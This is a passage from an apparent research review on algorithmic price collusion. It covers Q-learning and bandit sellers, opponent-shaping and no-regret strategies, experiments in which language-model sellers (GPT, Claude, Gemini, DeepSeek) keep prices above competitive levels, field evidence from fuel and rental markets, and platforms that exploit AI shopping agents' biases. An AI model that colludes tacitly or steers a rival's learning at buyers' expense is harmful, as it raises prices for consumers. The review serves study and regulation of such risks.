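Two companies that fish the same waters can face a similar dilemma. Each catches more by fishing hard, but if both do so the stock collapses. Restraint leaves enough fish to breed, so later catches are larger. The companies gain, and so do people who eat fish, although they may pay more while the catch is small. The extra profit comes from fish that would not otherwise have existed, whereas the two sellers' extra profit comes from their customers. (Fishing companies could also hold back more than the stock needs, just to raise the price, and they would then be in the same position as the two sellers.)

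Shaping agents did well in the apple-harvesting and river-cleaning games, which resemble the fishery. Neither game had customers, so these results are weak evidence of what the same methods would do in a market.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a research programme for making AI better at cooperation and described three possible downsides. The first is harm to people outside the cooperating group, as when criminals use online reputation systems to trade safely or sellers collude on prices. The second is that the skills that help agents cooperate also help them coerce. Understanding a partner includes knowing its weaknesses, and an agent that can make credible promises can also make credible threats. The third is that cooperation often depends on punishment, and groups often learn to cooperate by competing with other groups, so it may be hard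 to train agents to cooperate without also training them to coerce and compete.

Dafoe and colleagues still think that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill would probably be good overall. Cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, and they expect the side effect of harm to outsiders to be smaller than that benefit in most cases. They also expect gains in coercive skill to cancel out, much as two chess players who both train stay evenly matched. They offer this as a hypothesis, and price-fixing is a clear exception. In the example, buyers lose 180 while sellers gain only 100, and thousands of separate buyers can't easily organise a response.

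### Learning to punish a price cut

The usual explanation of how rivals keep prices high is that each would punish the other for a price cut. Suppose both sellers charge 9, and one earns an extra 100 in one round by cutting its price to 7. If the rival then charges 7 for three rounds, the seller that made the cut can earn at most 150 per round instead of 200. It loses at least 150 over those rounds, which is more than the 100 it gained. Two rounds of punishment might only cancel the gain.

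Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that simple learning programs can discover strategies of this kind without any instruction to do so. Their sellers used Q-learning. A Q-learner keeps a table that estimates, for each situation and each price it could charge next, how much profit will follow from now on. In this market, the situation is the pair of prices that the sellers charged in the last round. After each round the learner updates one entry:

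new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate in the new situation).

The learning rate α sets how quickly estimates change, and the discount factor δ makes later profits count for less. The learner usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random, and it makes these random choices less often as training goes on.

With δ at 0.95, charging 9 forever in the two-seller example is worth 200/(1 − 0.95), or 4,000. Cutting the price once is worth about 3,965 if both sellers then charge 7 for three rounds before returning to 9, so a Q-learner with accurate estimates would stay at 9. If this punishment lasted only two rounds, the cut would be worth about 4,007, and the learner would make it.

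*Beyond Human Intervention* (Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz, 2025) describes Calvano and colleagues' basic market. Two sellers, each with a unit cost of 1, choose among 15 prices, so each seller's table has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. Their products differ slightly, so the seller with the higher price loses only some of its customers. The competitive price is 1.47, and a single owner of both companies would charge 1.92.

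Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, use the same market to calculate how much buyers could lose. When the price rises from the competitive level to the monopoly level, the sellers' joint profit increases from 0.446 to 0.675. Buyers' surplus, which is how much more they would have been willing to pay than they did, falls from 0.715 to 0.327. As in the two-seller example, buyers lose considerably more than sellers gain.

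In Calvano and colleagues' experiments, the sellers consistently learned to charge prices above the competitive level without communicating. When one cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and prices then gradually returned to their earlier level. The same happened when the sellers had different costs or faced different demand, when the number of sellers changed, and under several kinds of uncertainty. Arslan and colleagues tested such learners with a smaller table. In five runs of a million rounds in which each seller kept the same visible rival, average profits ended between 71% and 94% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level.

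Q-learners can learn to collude even though they are naive, in that they treat their rivals as part of the environment, like the two learners that ended up defecting in the earlier result. A Q-learner's table separates situations by the rival's last price, and each estimate includes the profits that follow, so it can learn that a price cut reduces later profits. The learning rule also matters. Arslan and colleagues trained policy-gradient learners in a simplified version of the market and gave some of them the same information about past prices. None reached a collusive outcome in 265 final tests, whereas Q-learning did in the same market. Policy-gradient learners had more trouble finding a collusive strategy than keeping one, since those that began with one could maintain it if their choices were nearly free of randomness.

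### High prices without a threat

Many economists reserve "collusion" for high prices that sellers sustain by reward and punishment. On this view, if prices are high without any threat of punishment, some seller must be failing to maximise its profit. Sellers do sometimes fail to do so, and buyers pay the higher price whether or not there is a threat.

*The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) studies sellers that can't see their rivals' prices and don't know they have rivals. Each uses a bandit algorithm, a standard method that tracks the average profit from each price it has tried and gradually favours the more profitable ones. The sellers play a prisoner's dilemma like the two-seller example. If the rival's price is unrelated to the seller's own, a price of 7 always has the higher average profit, so the seller learns to charge it.

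But suppose the two sellers tend to charge the same price in the same round. Let s be the share of rounds in which the rival matches the seller's price, whichever price that is. Charging 9 then earns the seller 200s on average, and charging 7 earns 150s + 300(1 − s), or 300 − 150s. The high price looks better to the seller if s is more than 6/7, or about 86%. The seller rarely sees the profit from undercutting, because when it cuts its price, the rival has usually done the same in that round.

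Two identical algorithms that make no random choices always match, so s is 1. Douglas and colleagues prove that such pairs always end at the high price. Pairs that never stop experimenting at random never stay there in the long run, and pairs that experiment at first and then stop sometimes do, depending on chance early on. This is a problem for buyers because a company has good reason to avoid an algorithm that keeps trying random prices forever. If the company had no competitors, such an algorithm would earn less in the long run than one that eventually stopped.

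Sellers that estimate a demand curve can make a similar mistake. In one market simulated in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026), a seller's sales are 2.5 minus its own price plus 0.4 times its rival's price. The competitive price is 1.56, and a cartel would charge 2.08, which maximises the sellers' joint revenue. Suppose a seller looks only at its own prices and sales, and the two prices have always moved together. When it raises its price by 1, its sales fall by only 0.6, because its rival's price also rises by 1. It concludes that its sales are 2.5 − 0.6 × price, and on that estimate its revenue is highest at 2.08, so it charges the cartel price without intending to collude.

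Prices that always move together are an extreme case. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) found that sellers who estimate demand in this way can reach prices above the competitive level even when their early price changes are uncoordinated.

### Meeting the same rival again and again

If high prices can come from learners moving together, prices should depend on whether the same learners keep meeting. Arslan and colleagues tested this with four sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market. In half the runs, each seller kept the same rival for all 8,000 rounds. In the other half, the experimenters re-paired the sellers at random about every 50 rounds. They also varied whether sellers could see their rivals' past prices and whether they could send messages, though the messages contained nothing useful. A Q-learning table set every price, and a small language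 model attached to each seller had almost no influence.

Keeping the same rival raised profits, averaged over training, by 27% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit (95% confidence interval 20% to 35%). The difference was positive in all 20 pairs of runs. The researchers registered this test, including the statistic and the number of runs, before collecting any data, which makes the evidence unusually strong by this field's standards.

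Profits rose even when rivals' prices were hidden and a seller could not see a price cut to punish it. Profits in these runs averaged 0.53 of the gap with a constant rival and 0.23 with changing rivals, and the difference between the two grew to 0.52 by the end of training. With visible prices, the difference by then was only 0.15 and its interval included zero, so a constant rival may mainly have made those sellers learn faster. The researchers had not registered this breakdown and made it after seeing the data.

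Longer exploratory runs showed the same pattern. After a million rounds with hidden prices, sellers with a constant rival averaged 0.65 of the gap, while those with changing rivals averaged 0.06, close to the competitive level. With visible prices, both groups' prices ended high, at 0.86 and 0.79. So changing a seller's rivals doesn't keep prices down permanently if sellers can see each other's prices and have long enough to learn.

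The high prices with hidden rivals weren't stable in the economic sense. In the main experiment, at 80% of the starting points tested for constant pairs, a seller that cut its price sharply would have profited immediately and its rival would not have responded. The sellers hadn't learned this. By the stricter definition this isn't collusion, and a better learner might have undercut its rival. The registered test of whether a constant rival leads to more punishment was inconclusive.

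Arslan and colleagues favour an explanation called "spontaneous coupling", from earlier work by Banchio and Mantegazza. When one of two sellers tries a high price, the other earns more in that round, whatever it charges. Two sellers that keep meeting learn from the same run of prices, and their estimates can drift upwards together. In exploratory tests with a plain Q-learner, re-pairing made no difference when each seller had only one possible rival, as this explanation predicts. One permanent rival raised profits by 0.23 over full re-pairing, but three permanent rivals raised them by only 0.05, with an interval that included zero.

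Other results fit the coupling explanation less well. When prices were hidden, the tables of sellers that had met became more alike, but about half of that similarity also appeared between sellers that had never met. A simpler explanation is that a seller with several rivals learns a reply to their average behaviour, which is more competitive. About half of the researchers' advance predictions about coupling were in the right direction, so the effect of a constant rival is much better established than its cause.

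The effect may extend beyond Q-learning, since it appeared in one of three families of language models in an exploratory extension. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that repeated play produces much less cooperation among language models when their co-players vary.

### Setting prices against a learner

High prices can also arise when one seller learns and the other plans around that learning. Suppose one buyer arrives each round, will pay up to $10, and buys from the cheaper seller. The product costs nothing to make, and sellers set whole-dollar prices. If the sellers competed, the price would be $1 or $2.

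Now suppose one seller uses a no-regret learner, an algorithm whose average profit ends up about as high as the best single price would have earned. The other seller randomly charges $4 in 60% of rounds and $10 in the rest, whatever happens. The learner could win every round by charging $3, but if it charges $9, it wins the 40% of rounds in which its rival charges $10 and earns an average of $3.60 per round. No other price does better, so it learns to charge $9. Its rival earns $4 in the other 60% of rounds, or $2.40 on average. The buyer pays $6 on average.

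*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this result. If one company commits to any no-regret algorithm, and a second then uses any pricing policy that earns at least as much as random pricing would, the average price ends up at a fixed fraction of the monopoly price. When the companies can choose from more closely spaced prices, the competitive price falls towards cost, but this fraction doesn't shrink. The proven fractions are small, but the researchers' calculations suggest that prices can reach at least 74% of the monopoly level. Both companies profit from the higher prices, so neither has much reason to change its algorithm.

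The second company shapes the learner in a simple way, by choosing prices for their effect on what the learner picks up. The company can't punish anyone with a fixed mix of prices, so a law against threats would not cover this strategy.

Low swap regret protects a learner's owner from exploitation, but it would not protect buyers from high prices. It limits a rival to the Stackelberg value, which in this market already involves high prices. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that a learner with low swap regret and a rival using a suitable fixed mix of prices can form a Nash equilibrium in the companies' choice of algorithms.

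The outcome is better for buyers when both companies use ordinary learners. Many common no-regret algorithms are "mean-based": they favour whichever price would have earned most on average so far. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that two such algorithms competing with each other reach the competitive price when the cheaper seller takes the whole market. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) extends the result to markets in which the more expensive seller keeps some customers. But *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) shows that some no-regret learners can still collude in Calvano and colleagues' market, and argues that learners cannot collude if they avoid dominated prices. A price is dominated if some other price earns more whatever the rival does.

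*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) replies that prices can't stay high if both sellers have low swap regret. In the dollar example, the planning seller earned $2.40 a round, although it could have earned $8 by charging $8 against the learner's $9. An auditor who checked both companies would see this large regret. The seller could correctly answer that the learner would soon have followed its price down, which is why it chose the mix.

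### Sellers that steer their rivals

A company can also influence a rival's learning by choosing how fast its own algorithm learns. In the two-seller example, cutting the price gains a seller 100 if the rival charges 9 and 150 if the rival charges 7. If the rival charges 9 with probability y, a seller following its gradient reduces its own probability of charging 9 at the rate

(γ/2) × (150 − 50y),

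where γ is its learning rate. As y falls, the expression grows. A fast learner that rushes down to 7 therefore makes its rival follow sooner, and both lose the profits they were making on the way.

*Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) shows that companies can gain by slowing their algorithms down in markets of this kind. In one example, where both sellers start with a 90% chance of charging the high price and the rival's learning rate is 1, the company's best learning rate is about 0.91. Prices always fall to the competitive level eventually, but buyers pay more in the meantime. In markets where undercutting gains more against an expensive rival than against a cheap one, learning faster is what slows the rival's move to lower prices, so each company wants the fastest algorithm it can get. The algorithms are ordinary naive learners, and the company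 steers its rival by setting the learning rate, so inspecting the code would reveal no shaping term.

Grondin and colleagues studied a seller that learns directly from observing its rival. This newcomer enters a market where an incumbent already has a trained pricing policy. It uses a neural-network version of Q-learning and trains on 4,000 observations of the market from before it entered and the 400 most recent ones. When its profits fall, it relies more on the recent data. The researchers trained one version to maximise its own profit and another to do well for both sellers. Both versions settled quickly while the incumbent's policy stayed fixed. When the incumbent suddenly dropped its price almost to the competitive level, the version trained for its own profit dropped its price too, then adapted again once the incumbent changed back.

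The idea builds on what Rocher and colleagues called "adversarial collusion", in which one seller exploits regularities in its competitors' algorithms in a way that raises every seller's profits. The competitors have little reason to resist, and there is no agreement for a regulator to find.

The newcomer trained to do well for both sellers has nearly the same shared reward that moved M-FOS from extortion to full cooperation, but here the sellers cooperate at the buyers' expense.

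Modelling a rival doesn't always raise prices, though. Wu and Zeevi compared sellers that ignore their rivals' prices with "informed" sellers that include them in their demand estimates. Informed sellers earned more, and prices became competitive when every seller was informed. These sellers predict the rival's next price and choose the best reply to it, but they don't consider how their own price will change what the rival does later. A shaping agent does, so Wu and Zeevi's result doesn't apply to it.

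Nobody tested LOLA, M-FOS or the other shaping algorithms described earlier in a pricing market, so their effect on buyers has to be inferred. In the two-seller example, fair cooperation is the worst outcome for buyers. Suppose one seller learns extortion and takes three times as much of the gains as its rival, as in Press and Dyson's example. Against a rival that always charges 9, it would charge 9 in six rounds out of seven and 7 in the other, earning about 214 a round to the rival's 171. Buyers would get the low price in one round out of seven, which never happens under fair cooperation. If the shaping seller exploited its rival as heavily as ShapeLLM's agent did, it would undercut the rival almost every time, and buyers would nearly always pay 7. But the rival might soon be driven out of the market, and the remaining seller could then set any price it chose.

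### How well do the simulations match real markets?

In a separate article, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues say that algorithmic collusion is a real risk, but that its seriousness is still hard to assess. Sceptics have several reasons to think the risk is small.

Learning takes a long time. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites a report that the average price on Amazon changed every ten minutes in 2018. At that pace, a million rounds would take 19 years. Experimenting also reduces earnings. When Grondin and colleagues trained Q-learners on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a learner that explored briefly and never fully settled earned 17% more over a million rounds than one that explored slowly and reached full cooperation. A company would probably replace its pricing software or its managers long before cooperation made up for the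 lost earnings.

One answer is to train the algorithm in a simulator first. But Bichler and colleagues cite work by Eschenbaum and colleagues in which collusion broke down when the trained sellers moved to a different market. Bichler and colleagues also point out that there is little evidence that companies use Q-learning to set prices.

High prices don't require slow learning or Q-learning. In Arslan and colleagues' main experiment, the difference between constant and changing rivals was already large after 2,000 rounds, or about two weeks at ten minutes a round, although each seller was learning from eight markets at once. Estimating a demand curve from past sales and then choosing the most profitable price is far simpler than Q-learning. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* describes this method as what many companies do.

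Collusion may also depend on how much sellers experiment. Bichler and colleagues cite work by Abada and colleagues in which Q-learners that explored enough did not collude, and neither did the sellers that kept randomizing in Douglas and colleagues' study. Researchers disagree about whether real sellers would explore that much. Douglas and colleagues expect a company to prefer an algorithm that eventually settles. Wu and Zeevi reach nearly the opposite conclusion for sellers that ignore their rivals' prices. In their model, the seller whose prices vary most learns demand well while the others keep losing revenue, so each seller has a reason to vary its prices more than the rest. Prices become competitive if all the sellers keep experimenting. When experimentation fades, the simulated prices end near the competitive level in some runs, near the collusive level in others, and in between in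 the rest.

Much of this disagreement comes from differences between the models. Wu and Zeevi include random changes in demand, which most of the theoretical work leaves out and which probably make their market more realistic. But their sellers consider only the next round's revenue when they choose each price. Their results are therefore evidence against the idea that ignoring rivals reliably leads to high prices, but they don't show what sellers that plan further ahead would do.

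Sceptics also question what the algorithms have learned. Grondin and colleagues repeated Calvano and colleagues' experiment and found the same response to a price cut. But when they forced one seller to raise its price, the other lowered its own, although it could have gained customers by leaving its price unchanged. When they held one seller's price just above the competitive level, the other didn't cut its price far enough and lost most of its customers. They suggest that the algorithms had learned to return to a familiar price after a disturbance, rather than to punish a rival for cutting its price. If so, companies using such software would risk losing customers, but buyers would still pay too much for as long as nobody disturbed the market.

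The last major objection is that most simulations use two copies of the same algorithm with the same settings. When Grondin and colleagues gave two Q-learners different exploration rates, the sellers no longer reached high profits together. Instead, the seller that was still learning exploited the one that had already settled. Two companies are unlikely to choose identical settings by accident, and agreeing to do so would probably break existing law. They could still end up with similar software if they bought it from the same supplier.

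Differences between sellers don't always help buyers. In Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' model, prices are high because one company learns and the other plans. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) also found that unequal pricing technology can increase collusion. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024) cites two studies that suggest the effect isn't limited to Q-learning. Both used PPO, a popular policy-gradient method, one in a ride-sharing market and the other in repeated price competition. Arslan and colleagues' policy-gradient learners did not collude in a similar market, so the details of the algorithm and its training matter a great deal.

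## Evidence from language-model sellers and real markets

Most of the simulated sellers described so far were Q-learners, which learn slowly. A language model can start setting prices at once and adapt to a market by reading past prices and its own stored notes. Experiments with language-model sellers therefore test how a technology that companies can already buy learns after release.

### Two sellers told to maximise profit

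Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer ran an early test in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), putting two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 in Calvano and colleagues' market for 300 rounds. Each copy received its unit cost, up to 100 past rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous round. It was instructed to maximise the user's long-run profit. The instructions didn't mention collusion or retaliation, or that the rival was a computer program, and the copies couldn't exchange messages.

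Fish and colleagues compared two wordings of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that profit came first, and the other pointed out that a seller usually sells more by charging less than its competitor. With the second wording, prices in the last 50 rounds averaged 1.69, about halfway between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. With the first, prices were substantially higher and the sellers' total profit was close to a monopolist's. Copies given the first wording also answered correctly when asked whether a lower price sells more, so the difference didn't come from not knowing this.

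A third wording added that earlier profit is better than later profit. The average price stayed at 1.69, although in theory this addition should weaken collusion, because future punishment deters a seller less when it cares less about the future. The sellers' notes were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars.

To check whether the notes affected prices, the researchers reset games to an earlier round and replaced a seller's notes with one sentence about avoiding a price war. Across 3,024 such tests, the next price rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. The effect is small, but it shows that stored notes can make a seller more cautious in the next round. A rival might be able to induce such notes by responding harshly to every price cut, without altering the seller's memory system, though the experiment didn't test this.

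In February 2026 the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2, a newer model with better reasoning than GPT-4. They used the wording that had led to the highest prices. GPT-5.2 still priced above the competitive level, at an average of 1.79, and profits were 43% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level.

### The model that raises the price earns less

When Fish and colleagues gave each seller a different wording, the seller with the first wording charged more, and its rival earned more. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (October 2026), Lee found a similar pattern among models from different companies. Lee placed four sellers in a larger version of the same market, with a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. The sellers ran on the cheapest current versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, with reasoning set as low as possible. Lee tested 11 combinations,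 each in 20 runs of 200 rounds.

The table shows eight of them. Sellers' gain is 0% at the competitive profit and 100% at the monopoly profit. Buyers' surplus is 0% at the monopoly price and 100% at the competitive price.

| Sellers | Average price | Sellers' gain | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 21% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | −19% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 76% |
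| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | −11% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | −1% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 32% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 69% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 94% |

The GPT sellers earned low profits because their prices mostly drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying, not because the sellers competed. This left both sellers and customers worse off than under a cartel. An authority that looked only at profits would miss this.

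Gemini had the strongest upward effect on prices. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00, well above the monopoly price, and every Claude seller opened at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which both models mostly stopped reacting. Because Gemini started and stopped at the highest prices, it tended to leave the whole market at a higher price.

Gemini's partners collected more of the profit. In the markets they shared, Gemini sellers charged an average of 1.85 and DeepSeek sellers 1.79. That small difference gave DeepSeek sellers 87% of the possible gain and Gemini sellers 59%. When a rival undercut a Gemini seller after round 30, the Gemini seller lowered its price in the next round only 22% of the time, so the undercutting continued. Across the six pairings, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. When one seller of each kind competed, Claude earned slightly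 more than DeepSeek.

Gemini led its rivals to high prices but kept the smaller share of the gains, whereas an extorter would keep the larger share. A seller that raises prices therefore isn't necessarily a successful shaping agent and may just be bad at defending its sales.

The effects of mixing particular models are uncertain. None of the two-model results remained statistically significant after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons. The fall in profits with one seller of each kind remained significant on one of the two main tests, and it was nearly the same in two separate batches of runs. Larger models, or the same models with more reasoning, might rank differently.

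### More sellers and more variety

Lee always used four sellers, but Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the number in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents based on the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. When the agents were told to value long-run profit, prices were 22% above the competitive price with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. Part of the increase with the third seller may arise because the competitive price, the baseline for these percentages, usually falls as more sellers join.

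More sellers seem to help buyers, but no number of sellers guarantees competitive prices. The four Claude sellers in Lee's study charged 43% above the competitive price, compared with 11% for the four sellers in Keppo and colleagues' study. The choice of model and the design of the market can matter as much as the number of sellers.

Keppo and colleagues also tested pairs of unlike sellers. Prices were 10% above the competitive level, instead of 22%, if one seller cared only about immediate profit, and 7% above if one had less access to data about its rival. When a language model faced a Q-learner, prices were 8% above the competitive level if the Q-learner kept learning and 2% above if it was frozen. But prices were 21% above when a large language model was paired with a small one, because the large one held a high price and the small one followed. Differences between sellers therefore lower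 prices only if they stop the sellers from settling on a common high price.

Instructions not to collude have had mixed results. Keppo and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini responded to a prompt to avoid collusion. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), a written ban produced no reliable improvement across six pairings of models that chose how much to sell instead of what to charge. Companies therefore can't count on an explicit ban to work, even though they can change prices with an innocent-looking phrase.

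### Language models against slower learners

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested whether a language model can take advantage of an ordinary learning algorithm, which the experiments described above do not show. They used a market where two sellers offer the same product and the cheaper one gets every customer.

In one arrangement, the model saw a summary of its own results every 25 rounds and chose a probability for each possible price. Over 2,000 rounds, it earned 71% to 72% of the two sellers' total profit against each of four standard learning algorithms, mainly by undercutting them while they were still experimenting with high prices. The slower algorithms need between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle when they play one another.

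The language model exploited the other seller's slow learning, probably without shaping what that seller learned. Bichler and colleagues closely reproduced the model's behaviour with a simple procedure that favours recently profitable prices, avoids large increases and contains no model of the rival.

Another arrangement came closer to shaping. The model saw every past price, including its rival's, and set one price per round. In one run, its rival was a program that raised its price by one step after a round with a sale and lowered it by one step after a round without one. From the third round on, the model matched the program's price. Since a tie splits the customers, the program always made a sale and kept raising its price. Both sellers reached the highest permitted price in round 21. But the program followed a fixed rule, and one run can't show how often this would happen.

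In this arrangement, 94% of the model's notes discussed the rival, for instance by mentioning price wars or the need to keep prices high. The model sometimes rejected a profitable price cut on the grounds that it would lower the rival's future prices. This kind of consideration defines a shaping agent, although a language model's stated reasons may not be the real cause of its choices.

The advantage shifted to the learner when it had more information. A seller that knows its rival's price and the market's demand can calculate what every other price would have earned, so it learns much faster from each round. One such algorithm set its price a step or two below the language model's and took 71% of the profit over 300 rounds. The model stopped charging its high price after about 200 rounds.

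The information a company gives its model also affects prices. Two copies that saw the full price history kept prices high when competing with each other, while two that saw only summaries ended with prices near cost. In further tests in a less competitive market, hiding the rival's price and summarising the history were the two single changes that lowered prices most. An inspector who checked only the model and its instructions would miss these differences in information.

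### What pricing software has done in real markets

Language models have begun to set real prices. Keppo and colleagues mention Anthropic's small shop run by Claude and Delta Air Lines' use of generative AI for some domestic fares, but say such systems are too new to have produced public data at scale. The field evidence therefore comes from older software, and its relevance to learning agents depends on whether that software learned, followed fixed rules or pooled data from competitors.

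The most relevant case is German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, didn't know which stations had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in pricing behaviour. Because stations that buy software may differ from those that don't, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from adoption across its brand, which they treated as a sign of its headquarters' decision.

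In a 2020 version of the study, Assad and colleagues report that margins, the difference between price and cost, rose only at stations with local competitors. Where there were two stations, margins rose only if both adopted the software. The 2025 review by Bichler and colleagues puts that increase at 28%. Better demand estimates should have raised margins at stations without competitors too, so weaker competition is a more likely explanation.

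Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov, describe the software as driven by AI, unlike older programs that followed rules. This makes the study the closest to direct evidence that learning sellers raise prices outside the laboratory. But the researchers inferred adoption from prices and did not examine the algorithms, so they can't show what the software learned. Clark and Ershov also discuss the possibility that competitors coordinate through a shared software supplier, in which case the programs would not need to learn from each other.

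The American rental market is a clearer case of a shared supplier. According to the Roosevelt Institute's *Algorithmic Price Fixing and Housing Justice*, software such as RealPage's YieldStar collects rents, occupancy and lease renewals from participating landlords and recommends a rent for each apartment. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, combined data on buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019 with their own records of which management companies used such software.

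Some of the effect was ordinary good pricing. During the 2008–2010 recession, landlords with the software charged less than similar landlords without it and filled more apartments. In the recovery they charged more and filled fewer. But rents were higher, and occupancy lower, in neighbourhoods where more landlords used the same program. Better responses to demand would have moved rents and occupancy in the same direction.

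Calder-Wang and Kim then estimated how tenants in ten cities choose between apartments, and compared two explanations of the rents. Before RealPage bought its main competitor in 2017, the data fitted landlords who maximised their joint profit better than landlords who each maximised their own. This held among users of the same program but not between users of different ones. The difference between the two explanations was about $25 a month per apartment in 2019. They apply it to about 4.2 million apartments nationwide and put the total at $1.5 billion a year, although their rounded figures multiply to about $1.3 billion.

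This is substantial evidence of harm to tenants but weak evidence about agents that shape one another's learning, because one supplier with everyone's data can coordinate prices directly. The researchers had no access to the algorithm and could not say how the coordination arose. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) also point out that shared information can change prices even when sellers don't collude.

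Repricing on Amazon involves even less learning. By 2015, algorithms helped set prices for about a third of 1,600 top products there, according to the review by Bichler and colleagues. Lee reports that Musolff found pricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion, and that Brown and MacKay found higher prices for all sellers when some could change their prices faster than others. Calder-Wang and Kim note that the software in both studies typically can't learn. It applies a fixed rule that sets the seller's price based on a rival's.

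A company could steer a learning rival even with software that follows a fixed rule and never learns. In the earlier two-seller example, suppose a fast seller always copies a slow seller's price within minutes. The slow seller then earns 200 by charging 9 but only about 150 by charging 7, because a price cut wins extra customers for just a few minutes. A naive learner in the slow seller's place would discover by trial and error that it does better to keep its price at 9.

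### Trading agents that hold back

Financial traders can also gain from restraint. A speculator who knows that a share is worth more than its price makes money by buying it, but buying pushes the price up. If several speculators buy heavily, the price soon reaches the share's true value and little profit remains. If they all buy slowly, they earn more at the expense of the people who sell to them. They don't have to message each other, because each can see the price move.

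Fish and colleagues report a finding by Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024) that speculators using Q-learning can sustain profits above the competitive level. The agents do learn, but the result comes from a market model, not trading records. Fish and colleagues add that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has expressed concern about AI programs cooperating to benefit a few sophisticated speculators, and that Gary Gensler, then its chair, pointed to evidence of machines cooperating in high-frequency trading. They again cite Dou, Goldstein and Ji for this, so the warning is not independent evidence.

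Shaping a particular rival may be harder in a large financial market than in a local petrol market. Many traders affect the price at once, and exchanges often conceal who placed an order, so it's hard to reward or punish one competitor.

### Buying agents with predictable biases

Sellers and platforms can also learn to exploit the agents that buy from them. AI shopping agents tend to favour products near the top of a list. In a test cited in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4, since superseded, chose from the top half of the listings 77% of the time.

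Affonso simulated a market with six sellers, one platform and one buying agent. The agent gave each product a score that rose with quality, fell with price and included a bonus for features that triggered its biases, such as a high position or a badge. Its chance of choosing a product was proportional to e raised to the power of the score. A bonus of 1 therefore multiplied a product's odds of being chosen over any other by about 2.7, regardless of its quality.

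The platform and the sellers were Q-learners, but the buying agent did not learn. The platform learned how much weight to give quality and sellers' payments when ranking products, and when to use badges and decoys. Sellers learned how much to pay and how much persuasive language to put in their descriptions. Affonso ran each version of the market 100 times, with 20,000 rounds per run, and measured buyers' surplus as the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

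When only the platform learned, buyers' surplus fell by 27.0%. When only the sellers learned, it rose by 9.6%, because the better sellers had higher margins and could spend more on their descriptions. These two effects add up to a loss of 17.4%, but when both learned, the loss was 37.1%. The platform sold the positions that the agent favoured, so worse sellers could buy them.

The platform's ranking rule mattered more than the sellers' honesty. In a separate test with fixed ranking rules, the sellers' learning helped buyers as long as quality had at least a one-third weight in the ranking, but it cut buyers' surplus by 69% when payments alone decided the order.

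The simulated agent's biases were based on tests of real models, but the agent itself was a formula. A real shopping agent might notice an implausible description or compare prices elsewhere. The simulated agent also didn't learn, so the platform and sellers were exploiting a fixed weakness, not shaping its learning. The simulation didn't test whether a buying agent with memory would learn to avoid bad sellers or to trust the ones that had already misled it.

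### No documented case of shaping in a live market

None of these studies documents a company deliberately shaping another company's learning agent in a live market. The petrol study probably involves software that learns, but it doesn't show that one station steered another station's software. The language-model experiments show sellers adapting to each other, but only in simulated markets.

Some laboratory results may not carry over to real markets, because learned collusion can fail when the rival or the market is new. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) paired colluding programs with others trained separately, and the collusion broke down because each program had adapted to one particular partner. This objection is weaker for language models, which have not trained against any particular rival and can adapt to a new one within a few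 rounds.

The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that shaping doesn't happen, because most field studies would miss it. An investigator would have to show that a rival's software was learning, that a company chose its prices to influence that learning, and that the rival's later prices changed as a result. The investigator can't establish the company's purpose from public prices, because a price cut meant to teach a rival's software looks the same as one meant to clear old stock.

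## What current law covers and where it stops

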